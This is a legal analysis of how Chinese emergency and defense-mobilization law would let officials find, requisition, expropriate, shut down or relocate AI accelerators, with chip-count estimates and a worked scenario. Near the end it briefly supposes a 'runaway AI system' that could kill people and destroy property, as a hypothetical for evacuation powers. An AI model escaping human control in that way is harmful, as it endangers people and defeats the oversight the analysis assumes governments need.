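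The official grade of the incident determines whether the *city* is the right government to act. Accidents have four grades, and as a rule the province directs the response to the top two, the city to the third and the county to the lowest. The Cybersecurity Law requires response plans to grade cyber incidents by their harm and scope. If this attack fell into the second grade, the province would be in charge and hold the power in Article 76. The city could still rely on Article 12, which is not limited to the government leading the response, but it would have to follow the province's direction. A company that receives an order should therefore check the grade early, because it is easier to argue that the wrong level of government issued the order than that there is no emergency.

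Article 10 requires measures to be proportionate to the harm, and if several would work, officials must choose the one that best protects the interests of companies and individuals. The city would have a weak case for requisition if another provider had 1,000 accelerators for rent, or if the company offered to run the search itself. Taking all 4,000 of the company's accelerators would also be hard to justify if the city needed only 1,000. Article 46 calls for local governments to sign agreements with suitable firms in advance for emergency supplies and equipment, and a city with such an agreement for computing might not need to requisition anything.

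The 30 days in the order would be an estimate. If the city's engineers had the attack under control on day 12, the government would have to end its response and return the cluster promptly. If the attack was still going on after day 30, the city could presumably extend the order, since the statute sets no limit, but the need for the cluster would still have to be real. The city must also file its emergency decisions and orders with the standing committee of its own people's congress (Article 25). This is a fairly weak check, because filing does not require the committee's approval.

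On these facts, the requisition is probably lawful if the city leaves the machines in the company's data center and its staff work on them there or remotely.

Moving the cluster is harder to justify, although Article 12 does not forbid it, and a power to requisition trucks would be useless if it did not include moving them. A move would be reasonable if the attack had cut off the company's data center or if the building had lost power. Otherwise, remote access would serve the same purpose with less damage to the owner. Dismantling 1,000 accelerators, with their networking and cooling, and restarting them elsewhere could easily use up much of the 30 days. The city would also need help to take the hardware beyond its boundaries, since Article 76 only allows it to *request* support from other local governments.

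Officials would need a different legal basis if they wanted to stop the cluster rather than use it, for example because the attackers' model was running on it. In an accident, Article 73 lets the government leading the response control the source of the danger and restrict or prohibit the use of equipment. That government could order the company to switch the machines off without requisitioning them.

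Neither statute allows the city to keep the cluster. Suppose the city decided after the attack that powerful accelerators were too dangerous to leave in private hands, and moved them permanently to a monitored building. The company would still own them, the emergency would be over, and the city would already have a duty to return them. The city could offer to buy or lease the machines. To take ownership by force, the state would need a valid expropriation under the defense statutes. Under Article 229 of the Code, ownership would then pass when the expropriation decision took effect, even if the chips were still in the company's racks.

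A formal state of emergency might give the government one other way to keep requisitioned accelerators. Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law allows such a declaration only in the gravest emergencies, when ordinary measures have failed or cannot work. The Standing Committee or the State Council decides whether to make it, and any extraordinary measures must come from existing statutes or separate rules that the Standing Committee adopts. The Standing Committee could perhaps adopt rules authorizing permanent expropriation of accelerators, but a city government could not.

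## Finding the accelerators and the limits of jurisdiction

Before officials can order anyone to hand over accelerators, they need to know how many there are, where they are and who holds them. They could probably find this out fairly quickly for large data centers in the mainland, because several ministries already count computing equipment for reasons unrelated to defense. Small clusters are harder to find, and the main problem with chips outside the mainland is jurisdiction.

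### The potential survey

The official count of resources that could be mobilized is called the potential survey (国防动员潜力统计调查). Article 26 of the revised Mobilization Law, in the text 人民日报 published, makes it part of the government's regular statistical system and requires continual updating. Statistical agencies and other government departments at the county level and above carry out the survey and pass the data to the mobilization commission's office at their level. Military planners depend on the results because Article 23 bases mobilization plans on the available potential as well as military requirements.

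The 2010 law already provided for a survey, but Xu Kui told Tong (佟) that the revision added a specific legal duty for those surveyed to supply accurate data. The Statistics Law penalizes false returns. However, a company only has to answer the survey's questions. The state sets these separately, and Article 26 doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether any of them cover accelerators.

After the state has decided to mobilize, the commission's office may also collect data directly if the ordinary channel can't easily supply it and the commission approves. For example, if a city's statistics bureau had only a total for computing capacity, the office could ask each data center for a list of servers. Article 26 does not mention entering premises or searching records. The Article 14 shortcut may not allow direct collection, for the same reason it may not allow requisition.

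Because the survey is part of the statistical system, the government may have trouble using it to requisition resources from a particular company. The Statistics Law forbids using data that identifies an individual respondent for anything but statistics. A company could argue that officials may use its return to estimate Guizhou's total capacity but not to address a requisition order to the company. The government would probably answer that Article 26 is newer and more specific, and that the survey's whole purpose is to find resources to mobilize. The government has the better argument, and it could avoid the dispute by taking the company's address from another register.

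### The data clause and the emerging-fields clause

In the April draft, which NPC Observer hosts, Article 7 only required the state to build a data-service system for mobilization. The enacted version adds that the state collects and uses data closely related to mobilization "in accordance with law" and keeps that data secure.

The addition makes it easier for mobilization offices to justify using other agencies' data. It probably doesn't let them demand new data from a company, because "in accordance with law" means the power to compel must come from other provisions, mainly Article 26. Hoffman described the draft's data provisions as a way to track in real time which resources are available and where supply chains might fail. That fairly describes the aim, but a live inventory of private equipment would still need a source of data.

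Article 8, the clause on emerging fields, was not among the draft's opening articles. It also commits the state to applying advanced technology in mobilization. Xu described it to Tong as a general provision that more detailed rules can later build on. Article 8 itself imposes no duty on owners, but those rules might one day require AI companies to register their clusters for mobilization.

### Civilian counts of computing power

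The most useful lists come from civilian agencies. The industry ministry runs a national registration system for computing centers. Shanghai's industry regulator told companies to separately register every center with more than 100 standard racks (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). A standard rack means 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is about 250 kilowatts. A server with eight Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-center accelerator, can draw around 10 kilowatts, so a room with fewer than about 200 H100s could stay off the register.

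A second count, in April 2025, came closer to what a requisition would need. On instructions from the state planning agency, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization asked telecom, cloud and computing-infrastructure companies for the number of chips in each facility, whether built, under construction or planned, and the share made in China. Companies had five days to reply and were primarily responsible for the accuracy of their figures. The planning agency also oversees much of the mobilization work, so mobilization officials would have easy access to the data.

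The ministry is now moving from periodic returns to automated monitoring. According to 央视新闻's *工业和信息化部：全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026), a state television report, it plans to cover all 31 mainland provinces and the main computing companies by the end of 2026. A separate national platform already monitors 1,129 computing facilities, as CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports from the National Data Administration's annual review. That platform can schedule jobs on 110,000 PFLOPS of capacity, about 7 percent of the national total for AI computing. (One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.)

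Under the industry ministry's 2025 plan for linking up computing power (工业和信息化部, *算力互联互通行动计划*), "public" computing resources also get standard identifiers. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report by the state research academy 中国信息通信研究院, says these identifiers contain information on a resource's location and specifications. "Public" seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers, so a cluster that a company keeps for training its own models might have no identifier.

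Energy inspectors also have a list of large computing facilities. *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, subjects computing facilities of more than 800 standard racks to energy inspections. Large clusters are hard to hide from an agency that can check their electricity consumption.

These systems mostly record facilities and capacity, and none was designed for seizing hardware. To issue an order, officials need an owner and a quantity. Suppose a cloud company in Guizhou reports 2,000 accelerators but leases 800 of them from a finance company. Officials could requisition all 2,000 from the cloud company, because "civil resources" include equipment that an organization uses or owns. To expropriate the 800, they would also have to identify the finance company. Monitoring software may not help much once someone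 has unplugged and moved a server.

### How many accelerators there are

According to CCPIT, the National Data Administration put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. If the agency measured 16-bit operations, as Chinese operators commonly do, that is equivalent to roughly 1.6 million H100s.

Outside researchers count chips instead and convert them into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed for 8-bit operations. The most detailed estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up sales, smuggling and access to chips abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling.

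| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Rented or built abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

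ChinaTalk's three domestic categories add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the official figure. Some of that agreement may be luck. The official figure probably misses small server rooms, while ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burned out. Including chips abroad, ChinaTalk estimates a total of 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague independently estimated the total from the computing power China's AI models need for training and use, and reached almost the same number. ChinaTalk still presents its estimate as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

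The number of physical chips matters more for relocation than their combined speed, since a slow accelerator takes up about as much room in a truck as a fast one. ChinaTalk's sales figures add up to roughly 4.4 million chips, excluding smuggled ones. But The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites an estimate from the market research firm IDC that about 4 million cards shipped in China in 2025 alone.

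The two figures are hard to reconcile unless IDC includes many smaller cards. It seems to, because its 2025 count of 1.65 million cards from Chinese vendors is nearly double what DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* implies for high-end chips that year. An order for "all accelerators" would be ambiguous in the same way, so its drafters would need to specify models or a performance threshold.

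The totals also go out of date quickly. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025. A list based on the April 2025 count would now miss a large part of the stock.

### Who holds them

No public source seems to divide China's accelerators by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts all Chinese companies into one category and leaves the breakdown for later work. The category has just over 5 percent of the world's computing power from leading AI chips. That figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. More is known about some types of holder than others.

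The state telecom operators publish the clearest numbers. China Mobile (中国移动) reported 112,700 PFLOPS of AI capacity at 16-bit precision in its *2026年半年度报告* (2026). That is about 7 percent of the national total six months earlier, though its share of the larger mid-2026 total would be lower. The figure includes both capacity the company built and capacity it leases, so the lessors may also be counting some of the same machines.

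Cloud companies are covered only by market rankings. The state academy's report on AI computing services names Alibaba, China Telecom, China Mobile, Huawei and Tencent as the market leaders, in no particular order. Two of the five are state carriers, so "cloud companies" and "telecom operators" overlap. Market share doesn't show how many chips a company owns, because the company may sell leased capacity and keep some of its own chips for internal use.

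Most leading AI developers worldwide rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If this holds for a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, officials would have to send a requisition order for its accelerators to its cloud provider. Large groups such as Alibaba both develop models and own data centers, so this distinction between developer and owner doesn't apply to them.

Figures for local governments are the hardest to interpret. 廉 (2026) reports more than 125,000 PFLOPS in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, 96 percent of it for AI, but this counts all capacity located in the city, whoever owns it. Many local governments also run platforms that pool and schedule machines owned by others, and Shenzhen's includes idle GPUs from across the area. A city may therefore be able to direct work to thousands of accelerators without owning any of them.

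### Chips abroad

More than a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's total is outside China, much of it in Southeast Asia. The largest uncertainty concerns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through the American company Oracle.

If a Chinese company only rents chips abroad, the obstacle to requisition is legal. The chips belong to a foreign provider and are subject to the law of the country where they are. A Chinese statute can't authorize officials to take equipment in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent, even if the words "own or use" in the definition of civil resources cover rented chips. At most, Beijing could order the customer in China to run defense work through its account, which the provider could close.

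Chips that a Chinese group *owns* abroad are a little easier to reach. Officials would still have no power to collect them, but they could press the parent company to have its subsidiary switch them off or ship them to China. Epoch AI explains that US rules generally let Chinese customers use advanced chips abroad through the cloud, subject to some restrictions. Shipping those chips to China without a license, however, would often break US export controls, and the host government might stop the shipment.

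### Hong Kong and Macau

The Mobilization Law does not ordinarily apply in Hong Kong or Macau. Under Article 18 of each territory's Basic Law (its constitutional statute), national laws apply there only if Annex III lists them. The Mobilization Law, the Civil Code and the Emergency Response Law do not appear to be on either territory's list. A mainland mobilization office therefore has no authority to requisition a cluster in a Hong Kong data center.

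Beijing could remove this legal obstacle. The Standing Committee can add a law to Annex III after consulting its Basic Law committee and the territory's government, if the law concerns defense, foreign affairs or another matter outside local autonomy. The Mobilization Law would qualify. The State Council can also order relevant national laws to apply in a territory if the Standing Committee declares a state of war, or decides that the territory is in a state of emergency because of turmoil its government can't control.

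Hong Kong also has its own Emergency Regulations Ordinance, a colonial-era law that lets the Chief Executive in Council make emergency regulations for the appropriation and control of property. Beijing could ask Hong Kong to use that power without extending any mainland statute to the city.

Whether officials can requisition a company's machines depends much more on where the machines are than on where the company is registered. China Mobile's listed parent is a Hong Kong company, but it operates through subsidiaries in all 31 mainland provinces, and the company describes its assets outside the mainland as insignificant. Officials could requisition its mainland accelerators as they could anyone else's.

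### Smuggled chips

Chinese requisition law covers smuggled accelerators in the mainland. They count as smuggled because their export to China breached US controls, and Epoch AI notes that selling such chips is not illegal inside China. The owner could hardly argue that a breach of American law exempts the equipment from a Chinese requisition order.

The state would have difficulty finding privately held accelerators. Sellers interviewed by American newspapers in 2024 described orders of a few hundred chips at a time, and some shops sold only dozens a month. Buyers of that size may fall below the 100-rack threshold for registration. They also have reasons to keep quiet, since publicity could lead American investigators to their suppliers. Some may also want to hide their purchases from Beijing, which restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

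The Chinese state may still know about chips that were hidden from Washington. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. If smuggling explains the gap, many of the servers were declared to Chinese customs, and a mobilization office could get the importers' names from customs records.

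### Foreign-invested companies in the mainland

A foreign-owned company in the mainland has no general exemption. The duties in Article 10 apply to "organizations", and a subsidiary incorporated in China is a Chinese legal person even if all its shareholders are American. Foreign investors have some additional legal protection against expropriation, but their equipment remains under Chinese jurisdiction.

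Foreign companies may not own many accelerators in China. Chinese telecom rules have kept foreign cloud companies from operating there directly, so they work through local partners. In 2017 Amazon agreed to sell the physical equipment of its Beijing cloud region to its partner Sinnet. If officials wanted accelerators in a facility like that, they would be dealing with a Chinese owner. They would be more likely to find foreign-owned chips in a small cluster belonging to a foreign manufacturer or bank, where the difficulties would be practical. The local managers might need instructions from headquarters, and the chips could be encrypted or depend on software that the parent company controls from abroad.

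## Taking accelerators under the National Defense Mobilization Law

Once officials have found a cluster and identified its owner, Chapter 10 of the revised Mobilization Law lets them take it if the state has decided to mobilize. The procedure works reasonably well if the army wants to borrow the servers and run them, but poorly if the government only wants them switched off or locked away.

### How expropriation entered the chapter

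For sixteen years the chapter covered only requisition. The original law took effect on 1 July 2010, according to Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010). The April 2026 draft revision still mentioned only requisition in the chapter's heading and six articles. The bill returned to the Standing Committee in August for what NPC Observer listed as further review, and the text that passed on 28 August included expropriation in the heading. Legislators therefore added the expropriation power after the first reading, so the official explanation of the April draft could not have mentioned it.

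The officials who briefed company managers in Nanjing's Gulou district that November also described the enacted chapter. According to 紫牛新闻, they said that once the state is mobilizing, a government whose reserves fall short may expropriate or requisition civil resources, including vehicles, premises and equipment. The exemptions, registration, receipts and duty of return they described match the April draft, so the draft is probably a good guide to the rest of the procedure.

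| Point | 2010 law, Articles 54–59 | April 2026 draft, Articles 61–66 | Law in force since October 2026, as Nanjing officials described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Requisition | Requisition | Expropriation and requisition |
| Condition | The state has decided to mobilize and reserves cannot meet the need in time | Unchanged | The state is mobilizing and reserves fall short |
| Who organizes a requisition for the military | Local governments at county level or above | Governments at county level or above, with no restriction to local ones | "The government" |
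| Record | Registration and a receipt | Unchanged | Registration and a receipt |
| After use | Prompt return, with the original function restored | Unchanged | The same, for requisitioned goods |

The enacted chapter probably runs from Article 63 to Article 68. The law gained two articles between April and August, and Chapter 9 already starts two numbers later than it did in the draft. If that count is right, legislators added expropriation to the existing articles instead of writing a separate article with its own conditions.

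The Nanjing account gives one condition for both expropriation and requisition, and no rule for choosing between them. On a narrow reading, expropriation is only for goods that are used up and can't be returned, such as fuel or food. Accelerators can be returned after use, so the government would have to requisition them. On a broad reading, the government may choose either power. The broad reading is closer to the chapter's heading, which puts no limit on expropriation. The narrow reading may be closer to the reason for the change, though no official reason seems to be public. Anyone drafting an expropriation order would need to check the promulgated article for limits that a short public talk might have left out.

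The Institute for the Study of War wrote that the government may now expropriate private property "instead of" requisitioning it, which implies more extensive and permanent control. The institute is right that expropriation is permanent, but the heading still lists both powers, so expropriation has not replaced requisition.

Article 51 of the National Defense Law, which already named both powers, is broader than Chapter 10. It allows their use to meet the needs of mobilization, without requiring a shortage of reserves. Its list of what can be taken also ends with "other properties" in China Daily's translation, while the Mobilization Law's definition of civil resources ends with "other goods" (其他物资), which suggests physical things. But Article 51 leaves the conditions to other statutes, so officials probably could not use it to avoid the requirement that reserves fall short.

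Before October 2026, a government that wanted to keep a company's chips could cite Article 51, but the Mobilization Law provided a procedure only for borrowing them. The revision appears to add most of the missing procedure for keeping them.

### From a shortage to a return

National Defense University professor Xu Kui told Tong that the revision should let the state gather resources quickly while keeping strict limits on its power. He named Chapter 10 among the chapters with detailed rules protecting the people and organizations involved. These rules give fairly limited protection.

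**Reserves.** A government can requisition private property only after finding that goods in reserve cannot meet the need in time. Article 42 of the enacted law, which 人民日报 published, requires the State Council and the Central Military Commission, or a body they authorize, to approve releases from strategic reserves once mobilization has begun. There is no public sign that China keeps a strategic reserve of accelerators. If it has none, a military unit's need for 5,000 accelerators would easily meet the condition that reserves fall short.

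The condition concerns reserves, and a carrier's working servers are not reserve goods. An owner therefore could not use it to insist that the government first use state-owned carriers' clusters or rent capacity on the market, though either would be sensible. That could change if the state built up a stock of accelerators. Article 41 encourages companies to hold larger physical reserves for the state, and a cloud company could in principle hold spare accelerators this way. If 3,000 of those could reach the unit in two days and it needed them in a month, the government could no longer claim a shortage of 3,000.

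Neither the 2010 text nor the draft specifies who certifies the shortage. A county government would rarely know what the national reserves contain, so it would probably rely on a statement from higher authorities.

Article 62 of the April draft lets four kinds of military organization ask for civil resources: active units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), its reserve units, the People's Armed Police and the militia. Including the militia makes a request easier to obtain, because the militia is a part-time force that recruits civilians. Xu told Tong that the revision counts technical specialists in the militia as part of the reserve pool. A local militia unit of network engineers could therefore be the organization that needs the accelerators.

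The 2010 law made local governments at county level or above responsible for organizing a requisition. The draft dropped the word "local" and required governments to act within the authority and procedure that the law sets. The change would let the State Council organize a requisition itself. For accelerators spread over a dozen provinces, one central order would be simpler than a dozen local ones, which might differ on dates and on which chip models they covered.

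Every organization and individual has a duty to accept a requisition only if it is lawful. A company that receives a requisition order issued by a regiment could therefore insist on one from the government.

The government must register the property it takes and give a receipt to the person or company that held it. The draft sets no deadline for the receipt and no requirements for its contents. A receipt for "one computing cluster" would be nearly useless in a later dispute over whether the cluster had included 40 missing cards. If the machines are leased, the government might give the receipt to the cloud company that uses them, so the leasing company should ask for its own copy.

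**Exemptions.** Governments may not take goods and housing that individuals and families need to live. They may not take similar necessities from kindergartens, care homes and other welfare institutions. Neither exemption would protect a commercial cluster. A care home's server for monitoring residents might qualify, if the home could show that the residents' daily lives depended on it. Hospitals and universities are not on the list. A statute or State Council regulation can add further exemptions, but a city government's promise to an investor cannot. (An embassy's servers are a special case, since the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassy property from requisition.)

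If the military needs the equipment modified, the government and the relevant military body organize the work together. The contractor must follow the military user's requirements and deliver on time. Converting a cluster might mean disconnecting it from the internet, replacing the network cards or installing new firmware. The same rule would probably cover larger jobs, such as moving the servers into armored containers.

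**Return.** The government must restore a requisitioned server's original function. It would fail to do so if it returned the server with military firmware and the server could no longer run the owner's software. The government owes compensation for property it cannot return or repair.

The chapter's last article covers requisition for military exercises and training, which both the 2010 law and the draft leave to rules made by the State Council and the Central Military Commission. The draft adds the word "等", roughly "and the like", after exercises and training. Under such rules the army might borrow 500 accelerators for a two-week cyber exercise without a mobilization order. However, the known rules of this kind concern transport, and only a generous reading would extend them to servers.

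### Which parts of a data center count as civil resources

The chapter reaches the hardware fairly comfortably. The difficulty grows as the object becomes less physical.

| Item | Case for including it | Case against | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed accelerators and servers | They are equipment that a company uses for production or services | Hardly any | Yes |
| Unsold chips in a warehouse | They are goods made for use in production | Nobody is using them yet | Probably yes |
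| Building | It is a facility and a place of business | Hardly any | Yes |
| Transformers, batteries and cooling | They are equipment or facilities | Hardly any | Yes |
| Electricity from the grid | The cluster cannot run without it | It is a supply, with separate controls | Probably no |
| Software | The server is useless without it | The law names software separately elsewhere | Installed software only |
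| Model weights | They are valuable and the military could use them | They are a file, and nobody can really "return" a copy | Doubtful |
| Cloud capacity | Chinese experts include computing power in mobilization | It is a service and not a thing | Only through the servers |

The best argument against counting software as a civil resource is that Articles 47 and 49 of the enacted text list equipment, materials, components, technology, data and software as separate items. If "equipment" or "materials" already included software, legislators would not have needed to name it. The corresponding articles of the 2010 law mentioned neither data nor software. The revision added both words to those articles, but its April draft left the definition of civil resources unchanged.

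On the other hand, accelerators in a cluster are useless without their drivers and the programs that distribute work among them. A right to use a server therefore presumably includes a right to run the software it needs, such as the operating system and the job scheduler. That right would not obviously extend to the company's source code or to a model stored on the same disks.

Requisition also fits model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, poorly, because it assumes an object that one party hands over and later gets back. If the army borrowed a developer's weights for six months and then deleted its copy, the developer would have had its own copy all along and could not check that the deletion was complete. The government could try Article 51 of the National Defense Law, since weights may well be "property" even if they are not goods, but that article sets out no procedure.

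Hoffman points to a different route, the revision's extension of the duty of priority supply to data and software. Under Article 49, once mobilization has begun, a company that supplies software, data or technology to a firm with a military production or repair task must serve that firm first. If a drone maker with such a task used a developer's model, the government could press the developer to serve the drone maker before other customers. This would give the drone maker access to the model without transferring ownership of the weights.

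Cloud capacity is easier to take indirectly. A reserved share of a provider's cluster is a contractual service, so the simplest approach is to requisition the servers that provide it and leave them in place. The government could also call on the operator under the rules on "defense service" (国防勤务), a duty to support military operations, disaster relief or public order. Article 58 of the April draft places this duty on telecommunications and cybersecurity companies, among others. A cloud company with a Chinese telecom license would struggle to argue that the article doesn't cover it, while a developer that only trains models would have a better case.

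### Whether anyone has to use the chips

The most important point of interpretation for plans to gather chips in monitored buildings is whether a government could requisition accelerators only to store them or turn them off.

The user of requisitioned accelerators probably does not have to be military. Article 61 of the April draft allows requisition to meet the needs of mobilization, which include civil defense. After a missile strike, for example, a city might need servers to restore its ambulance dispatch system, and Chapter 8 of the enacted law calls for local governments to organize that kind of rescue. The only request procedure in Chapter 10 is for military organizations, and a company could argue that this excludes civilian users. But the procedure seems designed to stop soldiers from seizing property themselves, and it would be odd to read it as stopping a city government from meeting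 its own wartime needs.

Requisitioning accelerators under the law is much harder if no one will use them. The Chinese word for requisition contains the character for "use" (用), and the duty to return property begins when use ends. The reserves test is an even bigger obstacle. It depends on whether the state has enough of the item, which is irrelevant if the government's aim is to stop a private cluster from running. Even a state reserve of a million accelerators would not achieve that.

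A government lawyer could reply that the enacted law's definition of mobilization covers "necessary" measures against a threat, and that holding dangerous equipment could be one. The lawyer could add that reserves plainly "cannot meet" a need to shut the cluster down, so the condition is met. This argument is clever but strained, because it would turn a test meant to protect owners into one that the government passes automatically whenever it wants to suppress something.

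Keeping accelerators in storage as spares is a way of using them. A PLA unit that runs 20,000 accelerators and expects several hundred to fail could reasonably requisition replacements and keep them on a shelf. Storing chips that nobody intends to run is not use, although the two might look the same to an inspector.

The government could also assign the chips to a nominal user. For example, a militia unit might run safety tests on 200 of 10,000 accelerators and leave the rest idle. The paperwork would look right, but the reserves test would still limit how many the government could take, because a shortage of 200 accelerators does not justify taking 10,000. The government would need a believable plan for using the other 9,800.

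If the state expropriated the chips, it would own them, so it could leave them switched off and would have no duty to return them. But it must first take them lawfully, and in the Nanjing account the same reserves condition applies. The government would still have to explain why it needed the chips. The law's special measures are probably a better fit for a pure shutdown, since they do not require the state to take the chips.

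### How long the state can keep them, and whether it can destroy them

Neither the 2010 law nor the April draft sets a maximum period for requisition. If the army were still using a cluster after three years, and mobilization were still in force, the government could argue that it did not yet have to return the machines. The draft requires no renewal or periodic review, so an owner would have no fixed date on which to ask for them back.

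Requisition is meant to be temporary. If it lasts until an accelerator is worthless, the state gets everything ownership would give it, and the owner keeps only the title. The revision strengthens the case against such indefinite requisition. Under the 2010 Mobilization Law, a government that needed a machine for its whole working life could not compel its sale, so it could claim that a very long requisition was its only option. The revised law provides for expropriation in that situation.

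The law sets no fixed time limit for a court or a careful official to apply. A sensible test would be whether the government still had a definite use for the accelerators that could end. A requisition "until the end of the current air-defense campaign" would pass, even if nobody knew the date, but one "until AI is safe" probably wouldn't. Lifting the mobilization under Article 19 should end the requisition in any case, because a requisition under Chapter 10 is one of the measures that mobilization allows.

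The law treats destruction similarly. It provides compensation for property that is lost or beyond repair, so it plainly allows for some requisitioned property being destroyed. If a missile hits the data center while the army is using it, the requisition does not become unlawful. The same is probably true if engineers run the chips so hard that some burn out, as long as the work required it.

Requisitioned accelerators might be damaged by accident, as a borrowed car might be, but requisition does not give the state an owner's power to destroy them deliberately. To do that, the state would first have to expropriate them. Officials also face discipline if they use requisitioned property in breach of the rules and cause serious damage, or if they fail to return it as required.

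Even then, the purpose could be disputed. The government could most easily defend destroying accelerators to keep them from an enemy in wartime. If an enemy force were about to capture a coastal data center, destroying 10,000 accelerators there would have an ordinary military purpose. Destroying them because the government thought the country had too much computing power would be much harder to reconcile with the law's purpose. In both cases, the government would still have trouble meeting the reserves test, because it does not need the chips for itself. A commander under fire would probably rely on military necessity and address the Chapter 10 questions afterwards.

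### A private cluster of 10,000 accelerators

Suppose the Standing Committee has ordered partial mobilization in a province after sustained attacks on military networks. A PLA cyber-defense unit wants to train a model that can find intruders in those networks. It needs 10,000 linked accelerators for six months, starting in five days. A private cloud company in the provincial capital has a cluster of that size, made up of 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each. The company owns 7,000 of the accelerators and leases 3,000 from a finance company.

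The unit sends its request to the provincial government through the military chain of command. A good request would give the number and type of accelerators, the network speed between them, the dates and the reason. It should describe the need without naming the company, because the government is supposed to check reserves before it chooses whose property to take. The government finds no accelerators in reserve. A state carrier could free 3,000 within three weeks, but these are not reserve goods, and they would be too few and arrive too late.

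The provincial government leaves the cluster where it is, because the 1,250 servers would draw about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, at roughly 10 kilowatts each, and few other buildings in the province could house them at five days' notice. Its order covers the servers, storage, network switches and cables, and the use of that part of the building with its power and cooling equipment. If the order covered only "10,000 accelerators", the unit would have no way to run them.

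The province addresses the order to the cloud company and notifies the finance company about its 3,000 accelerators. It chooses requisition because the unit has asked for six months' use. The cloud company objects that 40 customers are using the cluster, including a hospital group. No exemption covers these customers, though the province would be wise to leave the hospitals some capacity elsewhere. The order does not cover customers' data or models, so it gives customers 48 hours to copy their files and wipe the disks. Article 11 of the enacted law requires anyone who learns trade secrets during mobilization work to keep them confidential, but customers would be safer not to rely on that.

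The unit also wants 30 of the company's engineers to run the machines. An order for equipment doesn't cover staff, so the province has to call them up separately for defense service. Under the April draft, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe this service, with exceptions such as pregnancy and illness. Specialists can be called up for particular tasks at any age. The company would keep paying the engineers' normal wages and benefits during their service.

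On the fifth day, the company and the province inspect the cluster together before the handover and find that 60 accelerators have already failed. The province registers the equipment and issues a receipt for 9,940 working accelerators and 60 faulty ones, listing serial numbers, running hours and the owner of each server. The law may not require this much detail, but without it the company could later have to pay for faults that the army caused, or the province for faults that existed before the handover.

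If the unit decided in month five to keep the machines permanently, the province would have to make a separate decision to expropriate them and show that the conditions for expropriation were met at that time.

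## Orders to move or restrict equipment without taking it

If the government only wants to control where accelerators are or whether they run, it may not need to take them. The Mobilization Law also lets the authorities evacuate goods, restrict what companies do with them and call up workers to move them. The company keeps ownership, and none of these orders depends on a shortage of reserves, so they are easier to justify than a requisition. But legislators wrote these powers for wartime, and most would have to be read broadly to cover gathering chips in a building the government chooses.

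### Evacuation and concealment

Under Article 55 of the enacted law, once the state has decided to mobilize, governments decide on and organize the evacuation and concealment (疏散和隐蔽) of people and goods. Each area's own government decides on moves within that area, and the next government up that covers both areas decides on moves between them. Units with evacuation tasks must finish them in the time the government sets. The article, as published in People's Daily, has the same wording as Article 53 of the April draft.

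Suppose a cloud company has a cluster in Xiamen, on the coast opposite Taiwan. The city could order the cluster moved to a tunnel in another district, and Fujian province could order it moved to an inland city such as Sanming. Only the State Council could order it moved to Guizhou, another province. None of them would have to requisition anything, and the company could go on renting out the machines once they were running again.

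The article refers to "goods" (物资), a word that often means supplies such as grain and fuel. The company might argue that installed servers are equipment, which Article 54 names separately. But the definition of civil resources lists facilities, equipment, premises and "other goods", which implies that equipment is a kind of goods. This reading has a weakness, because it also makes premises a kind of goods, and buildings can't be evacuated. Still, the government would probably win, because it would be odd for a clause meant to save property in wartime to cover grain but not servers.

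Article 55 doesn't specify how a unit is assigned an evacuation task. Presumably the government's decision names the unit, and the natural choice is the owner, whose engineers know how to take the cluster apart. Officials may have settled much of this beforehand, because Article 22 requires each province to write an overall implementation plan and the member agencies of the national mobilization commission to write special plans for their own fields. The industry ministry could already have a special plan for data centers.

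### Reasons other than an attack

Article 55 does not limit the reasons for an evacuation, but the rest of the chapter supports a narrower reading. Taken alone, the article would let a county move any company's property anywhere in the county, for any purpose, once mobilization had begun, and legislators are unlikely to have meant that. The chapter is titled "Prevention of and Relief from War Disasters". Under Article 50, it aims both to protect lives and property and to preserve the country's mobilization potential and its ability to keep mobilizing.

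The aim of preserving potential covers more than shelter from missiles. If an enemy cut the power to a coastal province or was about to capture a city, moving accelerators inland would keep them available. The aim probably also covers moving a cluster off a network under sustained attack. It probably does not cover moving accelerators closer to a military base for the army's convenience, because nothing threatens them where they are.

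The clause fits least well when the accelerators themselves are the danger. A government might argue that a runaway AI system could kill people and destroy property much as a war would, so moving the hardware out of the system's reach would protect both. But that argument requires reading "war disaster" as any large disaster during a mobilization, which gives the word "war" no effect.

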